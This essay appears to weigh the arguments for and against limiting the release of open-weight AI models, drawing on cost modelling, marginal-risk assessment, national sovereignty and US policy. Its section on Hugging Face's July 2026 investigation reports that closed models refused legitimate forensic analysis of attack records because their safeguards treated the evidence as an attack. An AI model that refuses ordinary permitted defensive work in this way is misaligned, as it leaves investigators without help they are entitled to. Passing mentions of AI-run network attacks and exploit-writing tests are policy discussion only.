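To compare the policies as a whole, Commey also counts the damage attackers do, the protection defenders provide, the other benefits of openness, and a one-time penalty because the laboratory can't recall the weights. In a simple version of the calculation, publishing becomes better than withholding once sophisticated attackers find substitutes fast enough. But if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, or the penalty for irreversibility is large enough, withholding is better no matter how fast they find substitutes.

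A temporary delay is useful if the selected defenders finish putting protections in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of that is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the defenders' yearly rate of deployment, *λ* is the sophisticated attackers' rate and *τ* is the delay in years. With Commey's standard values of 2.5 for *μ* and 0.95 for *λ*, a one-year delay works about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast attackers (4), it works about 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

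With every assumption at its standard value, the best policy was to give defenders the model 1.72 years before publishing it. Immediate publication with safeguards was a close second, and permanent control was well behind. Commey capped the delay at two years and warns against reading 1.72 as a recommendation. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, a delay in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with few safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of the assumptions, the share for permanent control ranged from 7.7% to 32.3%.

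Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the calculation, and the user has to decide how much weight to give a catastrophe. The calculation therefore can't settle whether a government should limit release, but it suggests different answers for different red lines. Delaying release may be worthwhile for a model that is good at hacking, since defenders can patch software quickly. New defenses against a pathogen take much longer, so a short delay achieves little, and giving irreversible harm a lot of weight favors withholding the model indefinitely.

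### Counting only the risk that a release adds

The second argument against a limit is about how to measure danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is already online.

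They proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

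Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also worked through two cases. The marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws seemed low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But the method can also count against openness. The marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable, because open models had made such images much easier to produce and there was no good defense.

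If only marginal risk matters, blocking a model that is no more dangerous than those already online is pointless. The best reply is that small increases in risk add up, and a regulator who compares each release only with the previous one never examines the total. In the example of ten releases, a novice's chance of success rose about sixfold overall.

The baseline has moved. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of summer 2025. A year later, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with open models that by then included the much more capable GLM-5.2. Both companies may have been right that their model added little.

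A defender of marginal risk can correctly answer that blocking the last release prevents only the risk that release would add. A fixed ceiling on total risk therefore works only if it stops the first model that would exceed it, because once that model is public, blocking comparable models prevents very little. The ceiling has to bind every developer capable of reaching it, so the reply about accumulation is only as strong as the reply to Stoica.

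The total can also fall between releases if defenses improve, which the fifth step allows for. But Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. In a later test by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 went further and wrote working attacks on Firefox, but a test run by researchers doesn't show that malicious users have done the same.

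Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their method as a complete basis for release decisions. It includes no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk, and it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

### What defenders do with open models

Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in provides a practical argument against limiting release. According to Commey's summary of the company's account, its staff used AI agents to analyze the attack records. They first tried leading closed models, which refused requests containing real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that treated the evidence as an attack. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines, so none of the evidence went to an outside AI company.

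Investigators handle the same material as attackers, so safeguards that judge requests by their content will sometimes block both. A company under attack may have no time to apply for an exemption. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

Research on AI safety also relies on published weights. The independent tests of tamper resistance, for example, would have been impossible without them. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, after which nobody outside the company can repeat experiments on them.

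Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse and that it could run itself, but such a model need not be public. Commey suggests that an organization could keep a vetted model on its own systems for emergencies, or that developers could offer identified investigators an emergency mode with isolated workspaces, tamper-evident records and a later review. Hugging Face recommended that closed models keep their safeguards and that defenders prepare a vetted model of their own.

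A release limit might not have affected this investigation. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so a limit that applied only to models near the frontier would have left it available. One incident also can't show how often closed models refuse legitimate security work or how long it takes to get an exemption, and nobody has published figures on either.

The reply works better for large organizations than for small ones. A hospital, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, may not be on any company's list of trusted defenders, but either can use open weights without being on one.

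### Concentrated power and dependent countries

Stoica also questioned leaving the most powerful AI systems in the hands of a few companies. A release limit would keep more of these systems there, at least those above the threshold. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model alone decides which outputs are acceptable for all its users, whereas other people can adapt an open model to different standards. When many products depend on one model, they may also share its faults.

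Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues against broad restrictions because companies want to control their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer can't control the weights after release.

Rules for reviewing models can also favor established companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its unpublished review process.

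Governments also have an interest in open release. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Seventeen start from scratch, 19 build on an existing open-weight model and four do both, so 23 of the 40 rely on someone else's release.

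Beijing's draft export controls showed how exposed such projects are. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the draft in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a sign that China might be moving away from its long support for open models. A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), judged that a cutoff could hurt start-ups and research institutions around the world even more than the Chinese industry. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a government could carry out a ban on open models, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

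The usual reply is that a country that builds on another country's open models still depends on that country. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. An article in Lawfare compares open models to the telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power.

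The telecom comparison misses one advantage of open models. A downloaded model keeps working if relations with the supplier break down, because nobody can recall it. This protects the country that has the copy, though it is also why red lines fail. The supplier can withhold only the next model, and a release limit would withhold that too. How much a country would lose under such a limit depends on the threshold. A government that wants an assistant in its own language may do well with a model far below the level at which hacking becomes a concern.

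The complaint about who decides is harder to answer. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a threshold, dozens of countries would bear some of the consequences without having had a say. Closed systems also carry risks, such as a security breach at the developer or political pressure on it. As Commey raised the assumed harm from such failures, the share of cases in which permanent control was best fell from about 26% to 13%. But open weights only partly correct the concentration of power. Kapoor and colleagues consider them unlikely to reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

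### Thin evidence, and what the United States has done

In 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The report, published in July 2024, advised against restricting them for now. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The critics think too little has changed since then to justify restrictions. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, and nobody has shown that open models are more likely than closed ones to start copying themselves.

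Waiting for proof that a model is dangerous is risky, because nobody can undo a release and developers can't see how people use open models in private. But a government that needed no evidence could forbid any model it liked. The objection that the danger is unproven is strongest for self-replication and laboratory work on weapons, and weakest for hacking, where Kimi K3 has carried out a complete attack on a simulated company network.

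American policy still favors open models, though less clearly than in 2024. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The review process that the White House showed companies on 4 August exempted open models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering models by American companies. Xinhua added that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities jumped.

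The process is officially voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls it a licensing system in practice. As of mid-October, the White House had not published the process, and Conner listed which models it covers as an open question. The government had also not banned Chinese open models or put their developers on the Entity List by then, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

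One possible defense of the exemption is that open models trail closed ones. When the government reviews a closed model, it learns months in advance roughly what open models will soon be able to do. But that warning helps only if someone acts on it, and a process that exempts open models makes nobody responsible for doing so.

Congress is considering bills to promote open models and bills to control AI. A bill that advanced in September would encourage the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). A Senate draft reported the same month would let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills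 on advanced AI by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release.

Only approval in advance could work for open weights, because an order to block a model comes too late once people have downloaded it. The software industry is already lobbying to keep open models available. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported an appeal by the Business Software Alliance, which says that businesses in many sectors benefit from the lower cost of these models (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

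### Paying for safer open models

Some critics of bans want governments to improve open models instead. Hedlin thinks that if the United States abandoned the field, Chinese models that he considers more dangerous would spread further. He also expects a treaty to be easier if both countries publish leading models, because their commitments would then be comparable. He has three proposals:

- The government would promise in advance to pay for American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
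- Agencies that need to customize models or run them on their own machines would prefer secure American open models when they buy AI.
- The leading closed developers would sell American open-model developers the right to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

The leading laboratories want a safe harbor from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose granting it to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbor would not protect a careful developer from lawsuits over harm its model caused.

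Both plans could improve the models that most people use, but they would do much less to stop someone who wants to build a weapon and can choose the least safe model available. Hedlin hopes that American researchers will develop safeguards that are hard to strip out and better ways to remove dangerous abilities. If they succeed, premise 3 will no longer hold and much of the case for a release limit will disappear. So far, filtering the training data is the only method that has come close, and it has worked best in small models.

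Both plans keep thresholds, so someone would still have to decide which evaluation score counts as a failure. Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, laboratories would not have to publish a model that failed, and under Hedlin's, the government would not pay for one. But a developer that wanted neither the money nor the safe harbor could publish whatever it liked.

### Alternatives to a release limit

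The objections point to four other policies. The table shows where each departs from the argument.

| Policy | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|
| Keep behavioral red lines for closed models only | Premise 6, for open models. Governments would rely on punishing people who misuse them |
| Limit capability during training | Premise 7. A release limit would prevent too little, because the dangerous model would still exist |
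| Delay release until defenses are ready | Premise 7, for a permanent limit, which would cost too much. A temporary one may be worth its cost |
| Accept the spread and strengthen defenses | Premise 7. A limit would fail or cost too much, and better defenses could prevent the harm instead |

Red lines that apply only to closed models would be close to current American practice. They would be useful, since the break-ins of summer 2026 involved closed models and the developers were able to stop them. They would also cover the most capable systems, though open models catch up in hacking within months. The policy may be enough for fraud and similar crimes, but for weapons it leaves an obvious way around the rule, since anyone a closed model refuses can download an open one.

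Unlike a limit on release, a limit on capability would also cover stolen models and models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. But legitimate users would lose the forbidden ability too, and regulators would have to supervise training as well as publication.

A delay is a release limit with an end date, so it needs the same tests and the same authority to block release. Commey recommends tying the end to concrete results, such as tested patches and support for organizations that couldn't protect themselves alone, rather than to a date. *Beyond the Binary* combines this kind of policy with the next one. It proposes making the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety while investing in safeguards and in society's preparedness.

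Strengthening defenses includes screening DNA orders and fixing software faster. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed. Attackers often have the easier job, because generating possible attacks can take fewer resources than testing every patch. Defenders may fall behind, and the result could be a pandemic. But governments need better defenses whatever they decide about future releases, because none of the other policies affects the models people have already downloaded.
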